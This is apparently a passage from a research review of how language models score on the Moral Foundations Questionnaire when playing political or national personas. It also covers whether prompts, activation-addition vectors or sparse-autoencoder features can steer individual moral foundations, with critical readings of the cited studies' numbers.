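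A tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation, because the same models gave suitably low scores on loyalty, authority and purity when they answered as liberals. Agreeing too readily in both roles would also raise both sets of scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, but the gap was much too wide on those three foundations. So the two explanations account for different errors.

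The human baselines are old, and conservatives may have changed since 2009. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small number of conservatives in the data. The small number matters less than they suggest, because an average over 500 conservatives has a margin of error under 0.1 points, while the models were off by 0.4 to 0.8. The age of the data is harder to rule out as an explanation. But Jeoung and colleagues compared their models with a newer sample, published in 2019, and still found loyalty and authority exaggerated. A change in conservatives also wouldn't explain why a biography produced higher scores than a label when the researchers compared both with the same people.

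The single fairness score is the least important of these explanations for the overall miss because it affects only one of the five foundations, but it does limit what the fairness results can show. GPT-3's low fairness score when prompted as a conservative could reflect a caricature or opposition to equal outcomes, and only a test with separate equality and proportionality scales could distinguish the two. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of the studies that have begun giving personas the MFQ-2, which has both scales.

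### Models of 2026

Published MFQ-1 scores for liberal and conservative personas appear to cover no models released after 2024, and scores for personas of any kind come mostly from models released by the end of 2025. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better or worse. Evidence from other instruments suggests that the exaggeration persists in models newer than those in these studies.

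*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model to answer as Republicans and Democrats who had read briefing material on the issues. The models' errors depended on which party a question named, even though the model, persona and briefing stayed the same. GPT-5.1's answers fit a stereotype of partisans as hostile to the other party, while Gemini's fit a stereotype of partisans as favoring their own. The researchers conclude that fixed partisan attitudes overrode the briefing in both models.

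*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared chatbots that played members of each party with 500 real Democrats and Republicans, using six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Both chatbots gave more extreme answers than the people they represented. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for such products by about one and a half standard deviations, while Republicans were nearly right about Democrats. The researchers found that a chatbot can still correct someone's view of the other side if its answers are closer to the truth than that person's own guess. This is much easier than matching a group's average, and an exaggerated conservative persona may manage it.

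## Models tested on the revised questionnaire, and how far their answers can be trusted

The studies of political personas used the MFQ-1, so they could not show whether a model playing a conservative scores lower on equality, higher on proportionality, or both. Several research groups have given models the MFQ-2, but mainly to study culture, by asking the questions in different languages or telling the model which country it came from.

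### Eight languages and two nationalities

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Russian. Each model answered 100 times in each language. Proportionality scored higher than equality in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

People in all 19 countries of the MFQ-2's second study showed the same order, but matching it is an easy test because a model only has to reflect that few people want everyone to earn the same. A steering target also specifies the size of the gap, which a model can get badly wrong even when it gets the order right.

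In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with the 515 Americans and 517 Chinese people who had answered the MFQ-2 for Atari and colleagues. They standardized each respondent's 36 answers, so that a habit of choosing high or low numbers would not affect the comparison, and then measured how similar the patterns of answers were. On standardized answers, their measure equals a correlation.

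All 20 models, including the Chinese ones, answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese respondents, with a difference in similarity of about 0.175. Telling a model that it was from China or the United States raised its similarity to people from that country by only 0.014, and asking in their language raised it by 0.017. About a third of the difference between the countries came from the care items, which Americans and models, but not Chinese respondents, rated far above the other items. Dropping the equality items made the models less similar to people in both countries, probably because models and people both rate those items low.

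The average similarity between a model and an individual person was about 0.21, so a model's pattern of answers accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in one person's. Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. National averages on the MFQ-2 therefore describe individuals poorly, and a model that matched a country's average exactly would still resemble few of that country's citizens.

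### Personas from 19 countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told six open-weight models which of 19 countries they came from and compared their MFQ-2 scores with the human averages from those countries. Each model answered 50 times per country. The table gives the published gaps between models and people, and the number of items on which the country made a statistically significant difference to a model's answers.

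| Model | Average gap | Gap for Japan | Gap for Egypt | Items that changed with the country (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | 3.84 | 0.62 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.01 | 4.34 | 1.26 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | 1.71 | 4.79 | 2 |
| Mistral 123B | 1.04 | 2.82 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.14 | 3.19 | 0.80 | 33 |

Münker calls the gaps mean absolute differences, which can't be right because several exceed 4, the largest possible difference between answers on a 1-to-5 scale. They are more likely to be squared differences than sums over the six foundations. If they are squared, the overall average of 1.69 means a typical miss of about 1.3 points, which is very large on a five-point scale. Sums would put Qwen 2.5 7B within 0.06 points per foundation of real Belgians, about as close as a second sample of 205 Belgians would come,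 which is hard to believe of a small model. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of any gap.

Japan had the largest gap for five of the six models. Münker takes this as a sign that models have trouble with East Asian morality, but Japan is the only East Asian country in the data, and for Mistral 7B it was the closest match of all. A simpler explanation may be that the poor fit has more to do with how people use a rating scale than with what they value. Japanese respondents chose the lowest numbers on most scales and Egyptians the highest, so a model that gives high numbers whatever its persona will fit Egypt well and Japan poorly, as both Llama models did, and a model that gives low numbers will do the reverse. Haslett and colleagues removed this effect by standardizing, but Münker did not.

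Münker also concludes that the models represent Western countries better than others. The published gaps don't support this, since they average 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones.

Münker's main claim is that models flatten the differences between countries. In Münker's chart, people's scores on loyalty, authority and purity vary a great deal between countries, while Llama 3.1 8B's loyalty and authority scores barely change. But the chart shows only two of the six models. Münker also says that the country usually made no significant difference to a model's answers, but this is true only of Mistral 7B. Across all six models, the country made a significant difference on 143 of 216 items.

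However, when a model gives nearly the same answer 50 times, even a shift of a tenth of a point will be statistically significant. The tests show that most of the models respond to a country label, but not how much of the real variation they recover. Significant shifts were most common on authority, with 29 of 36 tests (six items for each of six models), and least common on care and proportionality, with 19 each. Equality had 25.

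### A liberty scale that does not exist

Münker lists the six foundations of the MFQ-2 as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Fairness and liberty should be equality and proportionality. Münker provides the code only on request, but the paper's results table has rows for equality and proportionality, and the appendix prints the correct 36 items, none of them about liberty. So the error is in the names and not in the data. The paper's scoring key also mislabels the six authority items as "Care".

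These mistakes could easily make a target profile wrong. Suppose a researcher takes the six scores in order and labels them with the wrong six names. Equality becomes "fairness", proportionality becomes "loyalty", loyalty becomes "authority", authority becomes "sanctity" and purity becomes "liberty". Egyptians score far higher than Argentinians on purity, so they would appear to value liberty far more. A model steered toward a high "liberty" score would end up endorsing purity values such as chastity.

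Zangari, Greco and colleagues made the same mistake before Münker in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), where they wrote that the 36-item revision added liberty to the original foundations. They also listed a liberty item, about the government interfering too much in everyday life, as part of the original questionnaire. They gave that questionnaire's answer scale as 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, an error that would shift every MFQ-1 score by six points out of 30 if copied. Two of the survey's four authors later described the revision correctly in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*.

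Abbreviations are also an unreliable guide to which version of the questionnaire a paper used. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) applies the name MFQ-30 to a set of 16 statements that yields a liberty score, and *Tailored to you* (2026) uses "MFQ-1" and "MFQ-2" for the two halves of the original questionnaire. The only reliable guide is the items. If they cover equal incomes and pay for hard work, and the answers run from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well", the paper used the revised version.

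### The missing test of political personas

No published study appears to have given the MFQ-2 to models playing liberals and conservatives. The closest is *Culturally Grounded Personas*, by Candida Greco and two colleagues. They took ten traits from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity and national pride, and had a model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. A model then answered the MFQ-2 as each persona.

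Of the ten traits, only materialism consistently helped predict the equality and proportionality scores. In the survey, materialists put economic and physical security first, while postmaterialists put self-expression first.

| Personas | Equality | Proportionality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 1.81 | 4.82 | 3.01 |
| Postmaterialist | 2.76 | 4.19 | 1.43 |

Among real people, the largest difference in any of the 19 countries was 1.24. Both kinds of persona show a larger difference, and the materialists' is more than double that. A somewhat larger difference is understandable, because a group that shares a trait can be more extreme than a whole country, and some personas combine traits that hardly anyone has. The model may also have read "materialist" in the everyday sense of someone who loves money. Even so, a score of 4.82 out of 5 means these personas agreed almost completely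 with nearly every item about merit.

A political version of the test would have a human benchmark. The curves that Atari and colleagues fitted predict that someone 2.5 points to the right of the middle of the ten-point political scale scores about 0.30 points lower on equality and about 0.25 points higher on proportionality than someone equally far to the left. A researcher could give a model a liberal and a conservative persona, subtract the liberal scores from the conservative ones, and compare the results with those two figures.

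| Equality | Proportionality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 lower | About 0.25 higher | The model reproduces the real difference |
| Much lower | Much higher | The model exaggerates the real difference |
| Lower | Lower | The model plays conservatives as people who don't care about fairness |
| The same or higher | Higher | The model agrees with more items when it plays a conservative |

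The fairness gap nearly vanished when Smith-Vaniz and colleagues prompted models with explicit political labels. The conservative persona might have endorsed equal outcomes more than conservatives do, or it might have agreed too readily with everything. The MFQ-1 can't distinguish these explanations because it gives only one fairness score.

A far-right persona would be a harder test. People's equality scores rise again slightly at the far right, so a model that kept lowering its equality score as the persona moved further right would diverge from the human data.

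### Answers that depend on how the question is put

These scores matter only if a model's answers are stable and mean something beyond the questionnaire. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for both, using the original questionnaire to measure morality.

Stability was measured by counting how many answers stayed the same after a change that should not matter. Rewording the items had little effect, and most models were about as consistent as the 150 Americans who answered both wordings. But when the order of the answer options was reversed, most models changed many of their answers, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent.

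Qwen 2.5 7B also has the smallest average gap from people in Münker's study. The two results are probably related, because answers that depend on the order of the options tend to average out near the middle of the scale, and most countries' averages are also close to the middle. A small gap can therefore come from noise, and the MFQ-2 has no attention checks that might catch it.

### Stated values, judgments and choices

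Stable answers could still be a poor guide to anything else a model does. In the mildest form of this problem, a model's judgments of particular cases don't match the general principles it endorses. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Kirgis also used, describe specific acts for respondents to rate by how wrong they are, such as a girl ignoring her father's orders and taking the car after her curfew. A model could strongly agree that children should learn respect for authority and still rate the girl's act as trivial.

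José Luiz Nunes and colleagues compared the two instruments in 2024, using GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) reports that the models were highly consistent on the questionnaire but did not follow their stated values in concrete cases, which Nunes and colleagues called "moral hypocrisy". Jung and colleagues instead summarize the study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability. The study tested only two models, both now long out of date, so it is weak evidence either way.

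People's questionnaire scores can also differ from their moral judgments. In Voelkel and Brandt's experiments, liberals scored higher than conservatives on the care items but did not condemn harmful acts more strongly. A gap between a model's questionnaire scores and its judgments of acts may therefore come partly from the instruments.

Advice is closer to what people use models for. Jung and colleagues asked the models about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and had GPT-4o score whether the advice upheld the foundation at stake. A model's questionnaire score on a foundation, such as purity, was at best weakly related to whether its advice upheld that foundation.

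Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire does not reflect how models behave, which is a little strong for the morality results. They could compare only 16 models, because one did not follow the instructions for the advice task, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. They could therefore have missed a moderate link. But using the questionnaire as a stand-in for behavior requires evidence of a strong link, and they found none.

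Lekkerkerker's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology tested three small models, with one to three billion parameters, and compared each model's stated values with its choices. For each of 616 scenarios, Lekkerkerker first asked the model how far it agreed with a value, such as social justice, and then separately asked it to pick one of six actions that ranged from upholding the value to going against it. Lekkerkerker ran every scenario without a profile and with each of 64 moral profiles, which set each of six foundations (including liberty) to high or low.

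The published figures give the share of cases in which a model accepted a value and then acted against it, or rejected a value and then acted on it. They can also be used to calculate how often this would happen if a model's statements and choices were unrelated.

| Model | Rejected the value when asked | Rejected it when choosing | Contradictions | Contradictions expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
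| Llama 3.2 1B | 31% | 13% | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 10% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85% | 18% | 71.6% | 72.8% |

Gemma looks the most consistent and Qwen the least, but the last two columns are almost identical for all three models. Gemma rarely contradicted itself because it accepted nearly everything in both tasks. Qwen rejected most values in the abstract, then chose actions that upheld them. For all three models, the model's answer about a value helped little in predicting its choice.

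The moral profiles did not reliably make the models' statements match their choices. For Llama, 41 of the 64 profiles brought statements and choices closer together on the six-point scale, but only 13 reduced outright contradictions. The figures were 1 and 16 for Gemma, and 39 and 45 for Qwen. Qwen started with so many contradictions that almost any change was likely to remove some.

Models this small are a poor guide to current ones. Lekkerkerker cites earlier work that found contradictions in 20% to 30% of cases among larger models. Without the rate expected by chance, that range is as hard to interpret as Gemma's 13.5%.

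Neither study tested the question that matters most for steering, which is whether a persona that moves a model's questionnaire scores toward a target also moves its advice or choices by a matching amount. The donation task that Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-3 comes closest. The conservative prompt lowered both the fairness score and the amount donated, so the persona affected more than the questionnaire answers, but it did not move the model's donations toward the way real conservatives seem to give.

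## Whether steering can move one foundation at a time

A researcher who wants a model to answer as a free-market conservative would lower its equality score, raise its proportionality score and leave its purity score unchanged. The scales are useful as controls only if the researcher can change each one without changing the others, or can reverse unintended changes. Three studies from 2026 steered models one foundation at a time, but only one reports the effect on the other scales.

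### Which models were answering the questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas compared six open-weight models with 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel, who had answered the 30-item questionnaire in September 2021. Two of the models, both called NorMistral, specialize in Norwegian. They tended to write prose instead of a number, which is one reason the researchers scored probabilities instead of written answers. The researchers also ended every prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer:", because without it the smaller NorMistral favored 1 on nearly every question.

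Then they checked the models' answers to the two attention-check items. Passing required an answer of 3 or less on the math item and 4 or more on the item about doing good. Because 92.2% of the Norwegian respondents passed, Andersen and Dichas kept only the models that had at least a 92.2% probability of passing.

Three models met the standard and three fell far short. The exact threshold makes little difference because no model in any version of the test had a probability between 37.2% and 93.8%. The table also shows how the models responded to two kinds of persona prompt.

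| Model | Attention check | Contrast between the two group personas | Cut in d² with the Nordic persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Passed | 32.6 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passed | 21.9 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passed in one scale order | 20.0 | 77% |
| NorMistral-11B | Failed | about 11.5 | – |
| NorMistral-7B | Failed | 1.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Failed | 0.4 | – |

Qwen3-8B's probability of passing was 99% when 1 meant "not relevant", but about 30% when the researchers reversed the scale, so it was probably responding more to the digits than to their labels. With the Nordic persona, it passed in both orders. The questionnaire may therefore have measured little in this model without a persona, which makes its starting profile, and the 77% improvement on it, hard to interpret.

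### What the persona prompts moved

Each persona of the first kind described someone who holds the values of one group of foundations. The individualizing persona cared most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly. The binding persona cared most about loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions, and tradition.

Andersen and Dichas measured how much the three binding scores rose on average from the individualizing persona to the binding one, and how much care and fairness rose on average in the other direction. The contrast in the table is the sum of these two averages, with a maximum of 60. Gemma's contrast of 32.6 means that the two groups of scores moved by about 16 points on average, more than half of the 30-point scale.

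Prompts can clearly move the two groups of foundations in opposite directions, at least in models that pass the attention check. But each persona combined several concerns, so the experiment does not show whether a prompt about loyalty alone would have left authority unchanged.

The second kind of persona, the moderate Norwegian citizen, helped most where the model started furthest from the human average, and all three models ended with a d² between 2 and 3. Much of the gain could have come from the word "moderate". Before steering, Gemma scored about six points higher than Norwegians on both care and fairness, so any instruction to be less extreme would have helped. Testing the same persona without the nationality would show how much of the gain came from the word "Norwegian".

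### Steering with a loyalty vector

In the other half of the experiment, Andersen and Dichas used activation addition, a four-step method that Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. Write two sentences that differ in the concept to be steered. For loyalty, one speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country, and the other betrays them without hesitation.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average the activations over all its tokens (words or pieces of words) at one layer, here layer 15. This gives one list of numbers for the loyal sentence, h⁺, and one for the disloyal sentence, h⁻.
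3. Subtract the second from the first to get the steering vector: v = h⁺ − h⁻.
4. While the model processes a questionnaire item, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer, for every token: h ← h + αv.

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push. Andersen and Dichas used 5 to push toward loyalty and −5 to push toward betrayal. They made two more vectors in the same way, one for each group of foundations. These are Gemma's scores, with the unsteered model in the first row:

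| Vector added | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Average Norwegian | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | – |

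The loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, and lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 points each. Reversing the vector should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0.

The two group vectors did worse. The binding vector lowered all five scores. The individualizing vector lowered care and fairness and raised the other three, the opposite of what it was meant to do. The betrayal vector had the lowest distance (d²) in the table, which is a good reason not to treat d² alone as evidence of successful steering.

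Steering flattened the profiles of the two Qwen3 models. Their scores on the five foundations came within 0.13 points of one another with the loyalty vector and within 0.04 with the betrayal vector. The individualizing vector lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8 and raised its d² from 9.0 to 31.5. The binding vector lowered the scores to about 7.0, close to the minimum of 6, and raised d² to 38.4.

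Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that their setup was narrow. They built each vector from a single pair of sentences, although averaging over many pairs is known to give cleaner vectors, and they tried only one layer. The loyal sentence is also more pleasant than the disloyal one, so the vector may partly represent positive or negative sentiment. They chose α by trying four values on NorMistral-7B, which had failed the attention check, and did not adjust it for the other models.

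The steering may have been too strong. Under the binding vector, NorMistral-7B gave four different answers across the questionnaire at α = 5, two at 15 and only one at 20. The other models could have broken down in the same way at a lower α. So the experiment shows that this version of the method fails, but it doesn't show that steering loyalty by itself is impossible.

### Whether the scores moved as they do in people

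Among the Norwegian respondents, the correlations between loyalty, authority and purity are between 0.64 and 0.67. It is tempting to conclude that the three scores rose together in Gemma because they go together in people. The correlations allow a rough test. If someone scores 5.7 points above average on loyalty, the expected difference on another foundation is

r × (SD of the other foundation / SD of loyalty) × 5.7

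where r is the correlation between the two scores and SD is the standard deviation.

| Foundation | Change in Gemma with the loyalty vector | Expected difference in people |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | +8.4 | +3.7 |
| Purity | +5.9 | +4.0 |
| Care | −7.7 | +1.9 |
| Fairness | −7.8 | +1.4 |

Gemma's authority score rose more than twice as much as the human pattern predicts. Care and fairness fell, although Norwegians who score high on loyalty also tend to score slightly higher on both. This is only a rough comparison, because a correlation between people doesn't show what would happen if one person became more loyal. But the individualizing vector raised loyalty, authority and purity by 6.5, 8.4 and 6.9 points, almost the same as the loyalty vector did. Since the two vectors have different meanings, this suggests that both were flattening Gemma's answers toward the upper part of the scale.

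A more direct test would check whether Gemma's own answers on loyalty and authority rise and fall together. The design does not allow this, because the model saw each item in a fresh conversation and gave one fixed set of probabilities.

Kirgis looked for the human pattern across models instead, using the average ratings that 21 unsteered models gave to the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicts. Care correlated strongly with purity and authority but not with fairness. Kirgis suspects this is because every company tries hard to prevent toxic output, whatever its other priorities.

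Because people's scores on the foundations are correlated, moving one score alone is not always the right goal. Someone one standard deviation above the Norwegian average on loyalty, and exactly average on everything else, has a d² of about 2.3. If the other four scores are also higher by the amounts typical of someone with that loyalty score, d² is 1. A method that moved only loyalty would therefore produce a less typical human profile than one that moved the related scores in proportion. A researcher copying the profile of a real group wants some joint movement. Isolated movement matters more for an experiment on the effects of loyalty itself, or for correcting a single wrong score.

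### Separate directions in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues used much more material. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, covered two models. They later expanded it to 14, counting seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families both before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For each foundation they had about 200 short scenarios, mostly written by an AI model in the style of the Vignettes and reviewed by people. They built each vector by contrasting these scenarios with ones about mere breaches of convention.

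To avoid steering so hard that it broke the models, they limited the push to 20% of the typical size of the activations at each layer. They tested seven strengths, from −20% to +20%, at every layer. Within that range, none of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

They used the MFQ-2 to measure the effect. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer at which the matching score rose almost linearly as the steering grew stronger. That is much better than the Norwegian result, but partly because they searched dozens of layers for the best response and reported the response at that layer, using the same questionnaire for both steps.

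Steering moved some foundations much more than others. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the care score rose by 0.239 points per unit of steering strength, purity by 0.187, loyalty by 0.081 and authority by only 0.041. Yu and colleagues think this is because training an assistant to be helpful and follow instructions makes loyalty and authority part of what the model treats as normal behavior. Subtracting the scenarios about convention would then remove much of what the loyalty and authority vectors were meant to capture.

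They moved the scores more with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set (about 131,000 for this model). Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. For each foundation, the researchers took the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's vector and steered the model along the sum of those directions. This raised authority by 0.234 points per unit and loyalty by 0.301.

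To find out what the features represent, the researchers collected the web pages that activated each one most strongly, had GPT-5.1 describe the pattern, and asked five people to check the descriptions. In Llama, separate care features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Other features were only loosely related to morality. One feature classed under authority responded to polite, expert-sounding answers to questions, and a care feature in Qwen2.5 responded to descriptions of healthy low-calorie food. The method found no feature that clearly represented loyalty.

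The study reports only the score that matches each vector, so its results don't show whether steering moved one foundation at a time. A care vector that raised all the scores equally would look like a success. This could happen if the vector only made the model agree more, which would raise every MFQ-2 scale. The five vectors also share a baseline, so each may contain a common component that represents moral content in general.

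Other results from the same study suggest that loyalty and authority would be hard to separate. Yu and colleagues measured how well the models' internal directions separated Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority posts were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart at the best layer. Purity and authority posts were 0.82 apart in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. Purity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The models' internal groups are therefore roughly care, purity, and everything else, which does not match the theory's individualizing and binding groups.

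Overlap does not make separate control impossible, because a researcher can cancel a side effect with a second push. Suppose a loyalty vector raises loyalty by 1 point and authority by s points, an authority vector does the reverse, and the effects add up. To raise loyalty by 1 and leave authority unchanged, the researcher needs

loyalty vector: 1 / (1 − s²)

authority vector: −s / (1 − s²)

If s is 0.2, the two strengths are 1.04 and −0.21, both easy to apply. If s is 0.95, they are 10.3 and −9.7, which would probably push the model far outside the range where it works normally. Both values of s are invented, but loyalty and authority seem closer to the second.

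Experiments with a different list of values support the same conclusion. Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, such as power and tradition, by how compatible they are. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o toward power raised achievement by 0.49 points and lowered universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, by 1.10. Both changes fit the human pattern. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares ways of building steering vectors and finds that some shift related values as the theory predicts. Others reach the target value about as well but shift related values unpredictably, so a test of the target value alone would not distinguish the two kinds.

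### From foundations to politics

Yu and colleagues also tested whether moral steering changes a model's politics. They built a vector from authority toward care and asked each model to place itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. According to the theorists, steering toward care should make the answer more liberal. It did in only four of the 14 models. The answer became slightly more conservative in six and did not change in four.

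The effect was small even in the four models that moved as predicted. In the most responsive one, switching from the strongest push toward authority to the strongest push toward care changed the answer by about 0.27 points. Three of the four were raw versions of Qwen2.5, and the assistant versions of those three did not move. This fits the researchers' suggestion that models learn in later training not to state a political position.

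The same vector did better on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, where 64 of 84 results (76%) went in the predicted direction. Those results are not all independent, though, because one of the six measures is the average of two others.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, used prompts instead and got far larger political changes. They told each of 12 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2, that it had agreed or disagreed with every questionnaire item for one foundation. The model then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 political statements to score economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). The table shows the average difference in scores between endorsing a foundation and rejecting it.

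| Foundation | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |

Steering toward care or fairness moved the models mainly to the economic left and also made them more libertarian. Steering toward loyalty, authority or purity made them much more authoritarian and moved them a smaller distance to the economic right, though purity caused almost no rightward move. Authority had the most consistent effect, moving 11 of the 12 models toward the authoritarian end and leaving the other in place.

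Within each group, the foundations shifted the model's position on the compass in nearly the same direction. The shifts for care and fairness were about 2 degrees apart, and those for loyalty and authority about 4 degrees apart. But two political axes can't show every difference between five foundations, and Yuan and colleagues did not give the moral questionnaire again after the prompt. We therefore can't tell whether a model told to endorse loyalty also became more respectful of authority, and its political answers could reflect either change.

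The sizes of the shifts also need caution because the comparison is between two extremes, and hardly anyone rejects every item about care. The researchers recruited 100 people as a benchmark, but only for two broader ethical outlooks. One was utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the greatest total benefit. People who leaned toward it were 0.8 points further right on economics than people who leaned against it, while the models moved by 2.4 points. On the social axis, the differences for people and models were almost equal.

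The shifts grew when the model played a political strategist trying to win over a voter with the given moral answers. Authority then moved the social score by 9.3 points instead of 6.8, which is another sign that models exaggerate when they portray someone else's politics.

### Equality and proportionality as separate controls

Steering toward fairness moved the models left on economics in this test, as one would expect, because the MFQ-1 fairness scale leans toward equality. An equality prompt based on the MFQ-2 would probably have the same effect, and a proportionality prompt might well move the models right.

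Nobody seems to have published an attempt to steer equality and proportionality separately. Yu and colleagues came closest, since they used the MFQ-2, but they averaged the two into one fairness score. In that average, a rise in one and an equal fall in the other cancel out.

It is also unclear how well their fairness vector matches either scale, because it comes from scenarios modeled on the Vignettes, in which the fairness violations are mostly cheating and free riding. Someone who condemns cheating may want equal shares, rewards for merit, or both. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which compares the directions of foundations inside models, treats fairness as one foundation and adds liberty as a sixth.

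Human data give some reason to think equality and proportionality can be steered separately. Their scores are much less correlated (0.21 on average) than those for loyalty and authority (0.67 in Norway). If the side effects in a model were equally small, canceling them would take a push about a fifth as large as the main one. But Gemma's changes did not follow the human correlations, so a low correlation in people doesn't guarantee separate directions in a model. In the 2026 study of cultural personas, the materialist personas scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality than the postmaterialist ones. A model may have learned the two as opposite ends of one economic attitude.

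Yu and colleagues' existing data could answer part of the question, since the average includes each model's separate equality and proportionality scores. A proper test would need two new sets of scenarios. In one, people who did the same work would get different pay, and everyone else would get equal pay. In the other, people who did different amounts of work would get the same pay, and everyone else would be paid by contribution. But the first set would violate both principles, because equal work deserves equal pay under either one.

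A better pair of cases would use the $400 joint bonus for two people who worked 30 and 10 hours. Paying each person $200 violates only proportionality, and paying them $300 and $100 violates only equality. The researcher could make one vector for each kind of violation from many such cases, add each vector in turn, and record all six MFQ-2 scores. The scores on care, loyalty, authority and purity would show whether the vector had changed the model's view of fair shares or had only made it agree more with everything.
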